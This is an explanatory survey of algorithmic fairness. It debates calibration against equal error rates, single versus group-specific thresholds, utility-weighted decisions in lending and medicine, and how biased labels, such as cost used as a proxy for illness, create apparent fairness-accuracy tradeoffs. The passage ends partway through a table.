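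Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt prove in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that, in many settings, training a model without any fairness constraint is enough to produce scores that are calibrated across groups. As the scores get closer to the best possible ones, they violate equal selection rates and equal error rates more strongly. In those settings, pursuing accuracy favours calibration over the other criteria.

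### Are unequal error rates unfair in themselves?

Long argues that they are not. Any decision under uncertainty exposes people to a risk of error, and a fair procedure gives the same weight to each person's interest in avoiding it, which the threshold reflects. If mistakes are equally bad for everyone, using a lower threshold to detain one group means caring less about wrongly detaining its members.

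Long's main example is a teacher who marks papers from two sections of a course. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1 and 20 in Section 2, and 80% of the Bs in each section are correct. So 2 of the 20 papers that deserve an A in Section 1 get a B (10%), as do 4 of the 10 in Section 2 (40%).

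One of the four, Filbert, complains that being in Section 2 made the mistake four times as likely. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the teacher would have marked his paper the same way there. If the teacher had marked Section 1 a little more harshly, so that only 75% of its Bs were correct, Filbert would have had a reason to prefer Section 2, even though Section 2's false positive rate would still have been higher (40% against 15%). Long argues that a statistical gap cannot justify a complaint that a group was treated unfairly if the gap gives the group's members no reason to wish they belonged to another group.

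This works because Filbert would bring the same paper to the other section. Race is harder to treat this way. A black defendant who had grown up white might have faced less policing, had a shorter arrest record, and so received a different score. He could then have a reason to wish he belonged to the other group, although his complaint would be about how he got that record, not about the threshold.

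Equal false positive rates still seem attractive because people who would not reoffend seem to deserve the same chance of going free. Long thinks this intuition comes from cases without uncertainty. If 150 people are known to qualify for a trip with 120 places, a fair lottery gives each of them the same 20% chance of missing out. But a judge doesn't know which defendants would not reoffend, and can equalise their chances only by treating people with the same estimated risk differently. In Long's example of a programme that gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest, equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for black defendants, so some of them would miss out on money that equally risky white defendants received.

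Hedden's coin example supports a similar conclusion. The algorithm ignores which room people are in and makes the best possible predictions, so Hedden considers it perfectly fair, yet it violates every statistical criterion discussed in the paper except calibration. Hedden concludes only that none of the other criteria is necessary for fairness, and accepts that violating one may be evidence of unfairness. The argument is about predictions, not decisions, and Hedden allows that using different thresholds for different groups could sometimes be a good response to injustice elsewhere in society.

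Critics doubt that the example applies to real systems. Hedden acknowledges that rooms have no history of oppression and do not affect how coins land. One reply, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, concludes that Hedden's argument does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today, and that the criteria he rejects might even be necessary for some of the most widely used ones. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen questions the focus on calibration, arguing that in ordinary settings such as hiring, people do not regard a lack of calibration as enough to show unfair bias.

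*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) gives the fullest defence of using error rates to assess fairness. Calibration helps a judge know what to believe about a defendant, but fairness usually concerns what the judge should do. Hellman would compare the false positive rate with the false negative rate in each group. Criminal law has long held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, whereas airport security accepts many needless searches to avoid missing one terrorist. Applying the first standard to white people and the second to black people would plainly be unfair, and a difference between the groups in the ratio of the two error rates might be a sign of such unfairness.

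Hellman treats an unequal ratio of false positive to false negative rates as a reason to investigate, particularly when one of the groups has suffered discrimination, but concedes that it doesn't prove unfairness. In the clinic, the ratio is 3.9 in group A and 1.2 in group B, although the clinic gave mistakes the same weight in both. Hellman's position on thresholds is close to that of Corbett-Davies and colleagues. They expect that race-specific thresholds would trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard that American courts apply under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and Hellman agrees that separate thresholds would treat people differently because of their race.

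### When a single threshold can be unfair

The case for one threshold is strongest under three conditions, each of which can fail: p is estimated equally well for everyone, c is the same for everyone, and nothing is wrong with how people came to have their p.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues show how a calibrated score can discriminate under a single threshold. Suppose 20% of black defendants and 20% of white defendants would reoffend, and a court detains anyone whose risk is above 30%. The court uses prior arrests to give black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores that information for white defendants and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated, yet the court detains the riskiest black defendants and no white defendants. In redlining, American lenders similarly judged minority applicants by their neighbourhood alone, and so refused loans to people who would have qualified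 as individuals. Leaving out useful information through neglect can have the same effect as leaving it out in order to discriminate.

The clinic could make this mistake too. If it had no useful test for group B, its best estimate for every patient there would be the group average of 25%. That is below the cut-off, so it would treat nobody in B, including the 19 people it would otherwise have treated successfully. Statistical parity would be a poor remedy because the clinic would have to treat 60 patients in B by lottery. On average, only 15 of them would benefit, and total utility would fall from 12 to 9. A test that worked for B would restore the 19 successful treatments, so the conflict here comes from missing information.

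Scores can also be miscalibrated. In one of Long's examples, a score of 8 means an 80% risk for white defendants but a 60% risk for black defendants. A judge who detains everyone with an 8 unknowingly applies a lower threshold to black defendants. Recording the wrong outcome, such as arrests instead of crimes, can cause the same problem. Using group membership in the prediction can sometimes help. Unstable housing, for instance, might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for black defendants. Hellman argues that American law may allow a model to use race to decide how much weight to give such facts, as long as the risk cut-off is the same for everyone.

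Equal weights lead to a single threshold only when the harms and benefits of acting are the same for everyone. Detaining a parent who is the sole carer of young children, for example, does more harm than detaining someone without children. When harms differ, a utilitarian would compare each person's p with that person's c, so the thresholds would differ even without a parity constraint. If side effects were worse in group A and raised c there to 0.45, the clinic should stop treating A's patients with a 40% chance of benefit. It would then treat 20% of A and 40% of B while still counting everyone's welfare equally.

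Long accepts this and thinks that group-specific thresholds might be justified for bail, because there are many reasons to believe that detention does more harm to black defendants and their communities. A high false positive rate could matter indirectly by raising c for the people in a neighbourhood, if each wrongful detention does more damage where many people have already been jailed. However, harms to individuals are hard to estimate, and it isn't obvious which should count. Long asks whether a court should be more willing to detain irritating people because fewer people would miss them.

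Past injustice raises a different problem, because p may be accurate and still result from a wrong. Hellman gives the example of a model that uses education to predict reoffending. If black defendants left school early because their schools were worse, relying on the model means treating them more harshly because of an earlier injustice. Similarly, if people who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that considers this keeps them in prison partly because someone else wronged them. Hellman calls this compounding injustice.

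More accurate predictions would not answer this objection, and could make the problem worse by reflecting the effects of injustice more reliably. The objection also depends on what the decision-maker does with the prediction. If bad housing had made group A sicker and so more likely to benefit from treatment, a single threshold would direct more help to the people who had been wronged. In bail decisions, the same rule adds to the burdens of people who have been wronged, and in lending it denies them loans because past exclusion has lowered their chance of repaying. A utilitarian can count some of the later effects, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest that favouring minority borrowers might lead to a more productive distribution of wealth in the long run. But Hellman's objection would apply to the parole board even if keeping abuse victims in prison produced the highest total welfare.

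## Whether a more accurate model makes people better off

The first premise of Rigobon's argument is that the harm each person suffers equals the model's loss on them. A weaker premise would be enough. Suppose that for each person i

harm to i = a × loss on i + bᵢ,

where a is a positive number that is the same for everyone, and bᵢ covers whatever in the person's situation the choice of model doesn't affect. Total harm is then a times the total loss, plus a constant, so the model with the lowest loss still does the least harm. If the loss is 1 for every mistake, the condition means that each mistake makes the person it concerns worse off by the same amount. That can be false even when every label is right.

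### Mistakes that cost different amounts

Suppose that leaving a patient untreated costs 9 if they needed treatment, that treating a patient costs 1 if they didn't need it, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Let p be the probability that a patient needs treatment. A patient with p = 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 if the clinic leaves them untreated and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 if it treats them. The clinic should treat this patient, even though they probably don't need it. In general, treatment is better when

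9p > 1 − p,

which means whenever p is above 0.1. Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, give a general formula for such cut-offs, equivalent to Long's, which here yields 1/(1 + 9). The most accurate cut-off is still 0.5.

With 100 patients who all have p = 0.3, the most accurate rule is to treat none of them. That is correct for 70 patients and misses 30, for a total harm of 270. Treating everyone lowers accuracy from 70% to 30%, but the patients are much better off because total harm falls to 70.

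A designer can fix this by replacing accuracy with a loss function that gives the two kinds of mistakes weights of 9 and 1. This is consistent with Rigobon's argument, because the same loss function still applies to everyone.

More precise probabilities do help these patients. Suppose a new test shows that 50 of the 100 have p = 0.05 and the other 50 have p = 0.55. The clinic stops treating the first 50, and the expected total harm falls from 70 to 45. As long as the clinic uses the 0.1 cut-off, accurate information cannot make its patients worse off on average, because the clinic changes a decision only when doing so lowers the patient's expected harm.

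### A bank and its applicants

The clinic chose its cut-off for the good of its patients, but many decision-makers have other aims. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, give the decision-maker and the decision subject separate utility tables. Their example is a bank that charges 10% interest and loses the whole loan if the borrower defaults. For a loan of 1,000 German marks, the tables are:

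| Outcome | Bank's profit (marks) | Applicant's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Loan granted and repaid | +100 | +10 |
| Loan granted, borrower defaults | −1,000 | −5 |
| Loan refused, applicant would have repaid | 0 | −1 |
| Loan refused, applicant would have defaulted | 0 | 0 |

The applicant's figures are illustrative. A default leaves the borrower in debt, while a rejected applicant who would have repaid loses only the time it takes to apply elsewhere.

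If p is now the probability of repayment, granting the loan changes the two parties' expected utilities by

bank: 100p − 1,000(1 − p) = 1,100p − 1,000

applicant: 11p − 5(1 − p) = 16p − 5.

The bank gains when p is above about 0.91, and the applicant gains when p is above about 0.31. Applicants with p between these figures would benefit from loans that the bank refuses. The most accurate cut-off, 0.5, is best for neither party.

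Here, better predictions can make people worse off. Suppose the bank sees 100 applicants as identical, each with a 92% chance of repaying, and lends to all of them. It expects a profit of 12 marks per applicant, and the applicants gain 9.72 each on average. A more accurate model then separates them into 50 with a 97% chance of repaying and 50 with an 87% chance, which improves the average Brier score from 0.147 to 0.142. The bank now refuses the second 50, so its expected profit rises to 33.5 marks per applicant, while the applicants' average gain falls to 5.26. If everyone's estimated chance had started at 88%, the bank would have lent to nobody, and a model that identified some safer borrowers would have helped them.

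A bank can also profit from loans that make applicants worse off. Gupta and colleagues use the same utilities for applicants, but in their analysis of German credit data they assume that a default costs the bank only 1% of the loan. For a one-year loan at 10% interest, that would lower the bank's cut-off to about 0.09. The bank would then lend to people with a repayment probability between 0.09 and 0.31, who would be better off if it refused them. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that loans chosen to maximise profit can harm borrowers.

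### Weighing one party's gains against the other's

A utilitarian would count the bank's owners as well as the applicants, which means putting profit and applicants' utility on one scale. Suppose one unit of an applicant's utility matters as much as 50 marks of profit. The total gain from a 1,000-mark loan is then

(1,100p − 1,000) + 50 × (16p − 5) = 1,900p − 1,250,

so the best cut-off is about 0.66. A different exchange rate would give a different cut-off, and accuracy offers no help in choosing one.

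Rolf and colleagues study a general version of this rule. The decision-maker estimates how much selecting each person would add to profit and to welfare, takes a weighted sum of the two, and selects everyone for whom the sum is positive. Varying the weights traces out a Pareto frontier, the set of rules that cannot do better on one measure without doing worse on the other. In data on about 40,000 videos that YouTube had recommended, they found that such a rule could substantially raise the average quality of the videos with almost no loss of user engagement. The exact relative weight on profit and welfare matters less when welfare can rise this much with so little loss of profit.

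Hertweck and colleagues leave the weighing to the people involved, who have to answer six questions:

- How should we measure the decision-maker's utility?
- How should we measure the decision subjects' utility?
- Which groups should we compare?
- Which members of those groups have an equal claim to benefit?
- What would be a just distribution between them?
- How much of its own utility should the decision-maker give up to achieve it?

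In the lending example, representatives of the applicants choose to compare women who would repay with men who would repay, and to raise the average utility of whichever group has less. Hertweck and colleagues test about 40,000 combinations of cut-offs for women and men on German credit data. Most of the combinations on the resulting frontier would lose the bank money, but some of the profitable ones give both women and men high expected utility.

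The fourth question strongly affects the result. Because the representatives consider only people who would repay, the fairness score leaves out the harm to borrowers who default. The score is highest when everyone who would repay gets a loan. To lend to all of them, a bank that cannot predict perfectly may also have to lend to many people who will default, so a higher fairness score can come with more harm to some applicants.

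### The frontier when subjects' utilities count

Gupta and colleagues use five datasets, covering credit, hiring and sepsis treatment, to test whether rules that look best by predictive measures also look best by utilities. In the German credit data, they find the rules that best combine accuracy with equal true positive rates, then judge them by the bank's utility and the distribution of utility among applicants. Many of these rules are worse than rules chosen directly by those utilities.

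How much utility the bank loses depends on what fairness requires. The bank can keep about 98% of its maximum utility by using separate rules for women and men if the aim is to raise the utility of the worse-off group, but it keeps less than 75% if the aim is to eliminate the gap between the groups. The 98% figure may be partly due to the assumption that defaults cost the bank little, since such a bank already wants to lend to most applicants.

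Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove in *Fairness vs Performance* that if the fairness score depends only on each group's average utility, and the decision-maker may use a different rule for each group, every rule on such a frontier applies a cut-off to p within each group, without lotteries. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had shown that the best rules under certain parity constraints select people above a cut-off. Wilms and Heitz show that when the fairness score uses the subjects' own utilities, the best rule may instead select people below a cut-off.

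One of their examples could describe a treatment with severe side effects. The treatment is worth +1 to a patient who has the disease and −1 to a patient who doesn't, so a patient's average gain is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of having the disease. The decision-maker gains 1 from treating a sick patient and loses 0.5 from treating a healthy one, so their average gain is 1.5p − 0.5. The fairness score is the gap between the two groups' average utilities. Along most of the frontier, the decision-maker treats only those members of one group whose p is below a cut-off.

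This happens because the decision-maker wants to lower the better-off group's average with the smallest loss to itself. Turning away a patient with p = 0.9 lowers that group's total utility by 0.8, and the decision-maker loses 0.85. Turning away a patient with p = 0.6 lowers the total by 0.2, and the decision-maker loses 0.4, so the same reduction of 0.8 would take four patients and a loss of 1.6. The decision-maker therefore turns away the patients who are most likely to benefit. This is levelling down, and it can lie on the frontier because neither of the two measures is the patients' total welfare.

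Gupta and colleagues found that using lotteries for people near the cut-off often improved the trade-off. The finding need not contradict this theorem, which allows a separate rule for each group and lets a rule select people either above or below a cut-off. They compared lotteries only with rules that select people above a cut-off, and some of their tests required the same rule for both groups.

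### The weights implied by a classifier's decisions

Wilms and Heitz assume that everyone in a group has the same utility table. In reality, two people in the same group can gain very different amounts from the same correct decision. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, analyse this by working backwards from a classifier's decisions to the values that would justify them. They imagine a planner who distributes a limited good, such as credit, to maximise

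W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where uᵢ is person i's utility and wᵢ is the weight that the planner gives to it. The weights add up to 1, and an equal-weight utilitarian sets each of them to 1/n.

If the planner has distributed the good in the best possible way, moving a little of it from one person to another cannot increase W. Let mᵢ be person i's marginal gain, meaning the extra utility they would get from a little more of the good. Then wᵢ × mᵢ must be the same for everyone, so for some constant k

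wᵢ = k/mᵢ.

The more a person would gain, the smaller their implied weight. Suppose a lender's model sets credit limits for Ann and Bob, and a slightly higher limit would raise Ann's utility by 1 and Bob's by 4. These limits are best only if Ann's welfare matters four times as much as Bob's, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, even though the model may have been trained to count errors about them equally. If Bob gains more because he is poorer, the poorer person has the smaller weight.

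The proof assumes that more of the good always makes a person better off, but that each addition helps less than the one before. It also assumes that a single utility function applies to everyone, so people's gains differ only because their features and allocations differ. The planner is assumed to have a fixed budget and the good to be divisible. The proof does not depend on the classifier minimising a loss, so one could calculate such weights for decisions made in some other way. The weights describe how the decisions affect welfare and are not evidence of what the designer intended.

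Most of the decisions in this debate are yes-or-no, and Hu and Chen cover these only in a remark after the proof. They say that the result still holds if we replace the marginal gain with the whole gain from a positive decision. But the result is weaker in this case. If each person's weight is k divided by their gain, selecting anyone adds exactly k to W, so the planner would be equally happy with any other selection of the same size. What does follow is a limit on the weights. If the lender approves Ann and rejects Bob when it could approve only one of them, the decision is best only if

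Ann's weight × Ann's gain ≥ Bob's weight × Bob's gain.

Ann would gain 1 from the loan and Bob would gain 4, so approving Ann is justified only if her weight is at least four times Bob's. Equal weights would justify approving Bob. An accurate classifier can therefore be consistent with equal weights if it selects the people who gain most, but nothing in its training ensures that it will.

### Accuracy auctions

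A designer who knew how much each person would gain from a correct prediction could give more weight to those who would gain the most. But people have a reason to exaggerate their gains. Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions*, propose an auction to solve this problem.

They assume that each person places some private value on a correct prediction about them, and they define welfare as the average value people get from correct predictions. If everyone places the same value on a correct prediction, maximising welfare is the same as maximising accuracy. If the values differ, a more accurate model can produce less welfare, and there is no limit to how large the gap can be. Suppose one model is right only about nine of ten people, who each value a correct prediction at 1, and another is right only about the tenth, who values it at 100. The first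 model has an accuracy of 90% and a welfare of 0.9, while the second has an accuracy of 10% and a welfare of 10.

In the auction, everyone in the training data submits a bid, and the designer trains the model with each person's loss weighted by their bid. Sadi and colleagues prove that raising your bid can never turn a correct prediction about you into a wrong one. If your prediction is correct, you pay the lowest bid that would have made it correct, which is zero if the model would have been right about you anyway. If the prediction is wrong, you pay nothing.

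With these payments, people do best by bidding honestly. Suppose a correct prediction is worth 5 to Carla. If the lowest successful bid is 3, she can bid 5 and pay 3, and bidding more would not change the price. If the lowest successful bid is 7, a bid of 5 fails and she pays nothing, while a bid of 8 would make her pay 7 for something worth 5 to her.

Only people in the training data pay, and anyone who uses the finished model gets its predictions free. For many common linear classifiers, the expected total payment stays below a fixed limit however many people take part. A person pays only if their own bid changes their prediction, which can happen only if they are near the boundary between the model's two answers. With more data, more people are near the boundary, but each of them has less influence on where it lies. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, however, which judges each person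 by the most similar cases, total payments can grow in proportion to the number of people.

Sadi and colleagues measured the gap between accuracy and welfare using census data from New Jersey. Their model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The census doesn't record how much people value a correct prediction, so the researchers simulated the values in two ways:

| How they set the values | Effect of training for welfare instead of accuracy |
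|---|---|
| By hours worked: 1 for under 40 hours a week, 2 for exactly 40, and a figure they varied for more than 40 | Welfare up to 5% higher, with relatively little loss of accuracy |
| By the label: 1 for people earning $50,000 or less, and a figure they varied for people earning more | Welfare up to 23% higher, accuracy up to 21% lower |

In the second version, the number of correct predictions rose among high earners and fell among everyone else. At most 20 people were worse off in the main tests of that version.

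The 23% gap is weak evidence about differences between people. If a correct prediction is worth v to every high earner and 1 to everyone else, then missing a high earner loses v and wrongly predicting a high income loses 1. This is the same problem as the clinic's, with a cut-off of 1/(1 + v), and the designer could solve it without an auction. The 5% figure is more relevant, because the values there depend on something other than the label. But the researchers made up those values too, so the figure doesn't show how large the gap is in practice.

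The auction also assumes that everyone wants a correct prediction. That is reasonable for medical diagnosis or career advice, but a defendant who would reoffend wants the court to predict that they won't. Bids in money also may not reflect welfare. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that some people may be unable to afford to bid what an accurate prediction is worth to them. The model would then be more accurate for the rich because they can pay more, even if they have less to gain.

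### Utilitarian reasons to reject the most accurate model

A utilitarian who counts every unit of welfare equally can still give more weight to errors about people with more at stake. A designer with this view can therefore reject the most accurate model without valuing equality at all. In Rigobon's dilemma, this designer denies the link between utility and accuracy.

A fall in profit or accuracy under a fairness constraint is therefore not enough to show that welfare has fallen. Suppose a parity constraint makes the bank lower its cut-off for women from 0.91 to 0.80. If a woman with an 85% chance of repaying gets a 1,000-mark loan, the bank's expected loss is 65 marks, while her expected gain is 8.6 units, or 430 marks at the exchange rate used above. A study that measured only profit would report a cost of fairness, although total welfare has increased. The share of correct decisions would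 also increase, since she will probably repay. Other constraints lower welfare, and Hu and Chen prove that tightening a fairness constraint can even leave both groups worse off.

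## When the recorded outcome is the wrong target

Even with correct labels, the most accurate model may not do people the most good. Often the labels are also wrong. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but their data record whom the police arrested. Hospitals want to know who needs care, but have data on who had large medical bills. Employers looking for good workers train models on the people managers hired in the past. In each case, the designer measures accuracy against a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters.

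If the proxy is skewed against one group, a fairer model can look less accurate simply because it departs from the skewed records. This also undermines Rigobon's premise that harm equals loss. In the lending records that Cooper and Abrams describe, approving a creditworthy applicant whom the records mark as a defaulter would help the applicant, but the designer's sum, which weights everyone equally, would count the approval as a loss.

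### A health algorithm that predicted costs

The best-known example comes from American health care, where health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs for programmes that offer extra appointments and attention from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used, drawing on the risk scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of scores for its programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

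The algorithm doesn't use race. It uses the previous year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs, and its cost predictions are roughly calibrated. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were much sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

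Black patients generate $1,801 less in costs a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder for some patients to get care, and that distrust and doctors' biases may also contribute. A model that predicted costs perfectly would therefore still underestimate how ill Black patients were.

To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%.

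They then trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race, and changed only the label. These are the results for patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
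| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model that selects the most Black patients is also the most accurate of the three when accuracy is measured by illness. It appears to trade accuracy for fairness only when accuracy is measured by costs, because it captures the smallest share of them. Black patients make up 26.7% of those it selects, still well below the 46.5% in the simulation, probably in part because the simulation compared patients by the illnesses they turned out to have, which a model has to predict.

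Doctors, who had a say in enrolment, corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

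Statistical parity, which requires equal selection rates, would have given Black patients even fewer places than the biased algorithm did. They made up about 12% of the sample, so they would have received about 12% of the places. They needed a larger share because they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for White patients.

### How a wrong label creates a tradeoff

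In other cases, parity can move a model closer to the truth. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 job applicants, 50 of whom are qualified. The records wrongly list 20 of the qualified applicants in B as unqualified. One model reproduces the records, and another selects everyone who is really qualified.

| Model | Selected in A | Selected in B | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
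| Reproduces the records | 50 | 30 | 100% | 90% |
| Selects the qualified | 50 | 50 | 90% | 100% |

The second model satisfies statistical parity. A study that relied on the records would report that parity lowers accuracy by ten percentage points, when parity actually raises accuracy by ten.

Wick, Panda and Tristan found the same reversal in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019). They used simulations because they needed both the true and the biased labels. For some tests they generated all the data. For others they treated the rearrests recorded in the COMPAS data as the truth, then added bias to them. They measured fairness by comparing groups' selection rates, and accuracy by the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Fairer models tended to be less accurate when judged by the biased labels and more accurate when judged by the true ones. This advantage grew with the amount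 of label bias.

These results depend on the simulations' assumption that the true label is unrelated to group membership. Wick and colleagues acknowledge that this seems almost to beg the question, but reply that the assumption doesn't guarantee the result, since a model that guesses at random also has equal selection rates. But when they kept the unequal base rates in the COMPAS data, making models fairer reduced their true accuracy when label bias was small, and improved it only when the bias was large enough.

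They also simulated selection bias by making positive labels rarer in the protected group's training data than in the population. Two of the fair methods then overcorrected and became unfair to the other group, because they enforced parity on a skewed sample. A third method stayed fair and accurate because it enforced parity on a separate set of people without labels, which they assumed had no selection bias.

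### When a fairness constraint repairs the damage

Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that a designer who has only biased labels can sometimes find the rule that is most accurate on the true labels. The designer chooses the rule that makes the fewest errors on the biased labels while satisfying equal opportunity, the part of equalized odds that requires equal true positive rates across groups.

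In their model, the records are accurate for group A but not for group B. The most accurate rule selects the same share of each group and has the same error rate, η, in both, so the true base rates are equal. Each qualified member of B has a chance ν of being recorded as unqualified.

Suppose group A has 300 people and group B has 100, and half of each group look promising. Of those who look promising, 80% are qualified, as are 20% of the rest. The most accurate rule selects the promising people, with η = 20%. Now suppose the records list half of B's qualified members as unqualified.

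| People in B | Truly qualified | Recorded as qualified | Recorded as unqualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 who look promising | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| 50 who do not | 10 | 5 | 45 |

Most of B's promising members now appear unqualified. Rejecting everyone in B makes 25 recorded errors, while selecting the promising people makes 35, so a designer who cared only about accuracy on the records would reject everyone in B.

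Equal opportunity rules this out. If the designer rejects all of B, the true positive rate there is zero, so the designer has to reject all of A too. Rejecting everyone produces 175 recorded errors, while selecting the promising people in both groups produces 95. Selecting the promising people also satisfies the constraint on the biased records, because it selects 120 of the 150 people in A who are recorded as qualified and 20 of the 25 in B, or 80% of each. Random mislabelling leaves the true positive rate unchanged because it removes the same proportion of qualified people from those who look promising and those who don't. Judged by the true labels, the constraint reduces errors from 110 to 80.

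For this kind of bias, the repair works when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0,

where r is B's share of the population. The first term reflects how strongly A's records favour selecting promising people. The second does the same for B, and is negative if B's records are bad enough. In the example, the sum is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. With the same error rates, the repair would fail if B made up more than three-quarters of the population, and the constrained designer would then reject everybody.

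The full theorem also covers data from which some members of B are missing. If B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below a third, the repair works unless all of B's members are missing or mislabelled. Sharma and Deshpande (2023) prove in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* that the theorem's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also show that the conditions remain sufficient when some people's outcomes are harder to predict than others'.

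Whether a fairness constraint allows the right rule depends on the constraint and on how the data are flawed. Equalized odds forbids the right rule in the example, because selecting the promising people gives a recorded false positive rate of 20% in A and 40% in B. Blum and Stangl consider statistical parity inadequate too, but Sharma and Deshpande derive conditions under which it succeeds. It succeeds in the example because mislabelling people in B doesn't change how many of them look promising. But statistical parity can fail when people are missing from the data. Suppose half of each group is qualified, the features identify them perfectly, and half of B's qualified members are missing. The right rule then selects half of A but only a third of the people who remain in B.

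### Biases that the repairs miss

A designer could instead give extra weight to the people in B who are recorded as qualified, until both groups have the same weighted base rate. Blum and Stangl show that this works against mislabelling alone, or against missing qualified people alone, but can fail when different biases combine. Suppose a quarter of each group is qualified, including 60 of the 240 people in B. Half of those 60 are mislabelled as unqualified, and two-thirds of the 180 unqualified people are missing from the data. Of the 120 people in B who remain, 30 are recorded as qualified, which is still a quarter. The groups' recorded base rates already match, so reweighting changes nothing, although half of B's qualified members are still mislabelled.

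Reweighting can also do worse in experiments than this theory suggests. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines the simulations by Wick and colleagues and finds that reweighting corrected selection bias but not label bias. Equalising base rates can mislead with hiring data too. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), Sariola and colleagues resampled such data this way, and the usual measures then seemed to show parity. But a disparity of about 10% remained when they used data from audit studies, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ only in a trait such as race.

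The equal opportunity repair assumes that labels go wrong at random within B, and this often fails when a past decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and has to guess about the rest. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the true positive rate calculated from such data equals the real rate multiplied by

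share who would repay / share recorded as repaying,

and this ratio can differ between groups. Suppose 50 people in each group would repay and the lender approves 30 of them, so the real rate is 60% in both. If the lender's guesses bring the recorded number of repayers to 50 in A and 40 in B, the measured rates are 60% and 75%. A designer who closed that gap would create a real inequality where there was none.

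The measured gap between subgroups can even shrink while the true gap grows. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) deliberately corrupts labels, then tests models that mark out regions of an image. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, raising the corruption level from 50% to 75% reduced the measured gap from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%.

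Collecting more data of the same kind does not solve this problem. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) finds that label bias harms fairness much more than having few members of a group in the data, and that even weak label bias can have a sizeable effect. Bias can also build up if it recurs at each stage of a data pipeline. In Sharma and Deshpande's model, the equal opportunity repair can stop working after a limited number of rounds.

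### Cofone's argument against a general tradeoff

Cofone (2025) draws a broader conclusion in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, a draft paper for the We Robot conference. Cofone argues that every outcome a model predicts is a proxy that somebody chose. Nobody has data on which applicants will be good employees, for example, so designers often predict which ones resemble past hires. A fairness constraint that makes a model worse at predicting the proxy may make it better at serving the real aim. Cofone concludes that there is no general tradeoff, and that one arises in a particular case only under three conditions:

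- The definition of fairness does not itself incorporate accuracy.
- The predicted outcome closely tracks what the decision-maker cares about.
- The predicted outcome is not biased.

Cofone gives the example of a real tradeoff in a model that detects skin cancer in images. Biopsies provide reliable labels, and melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin. Statistical parity would therefore mean unnecessary biopsies for darker-skinned patients or missed cancers among lighter-skinned ones. Correcting a label does not make base rates equal. Where unequal base rates make fairness criteria conflict, Bargh and colleagues suggest that one strategy is to address the causes of the unequal rates in society.

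The first two conditions are too strict. Equalized odds can conflict with accuracy, although Cofone says it cannot because it incorporates accuracy. It requires equal error rates but not low ones. In Hedden's example of coins in two rooms, the labels are correct and the most accurate predictor has unequal error rates, so any rule with equal error rates would make more mistakes.

Nor does a noisy label remove a tradeoff. If a share ε of everyone's labels, less than half, is wrong at random, then

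measured error rate = ε + (1 − 2ε) × true error rate.

With a noise rate of ε = 20%, a constraint that raises the true error rate by five percentage points raises the measured rate by only three.

The third condition is the most important, but a designer can know that a label is biased without knowing how biased it is. In the example of the 200 job applicants, the records show 50 qualified people in A and 30 in B, but they could look the same whether the true number in B was 50, 40 or 30. Suppose A's records are correct and the designer can rank the applicants in each group correctly.

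| Truly qualified in B | True errors if the model selects 30 in B | True errors under parity, selecting 50 in B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 0 |
| 40 | 10 | 10 |
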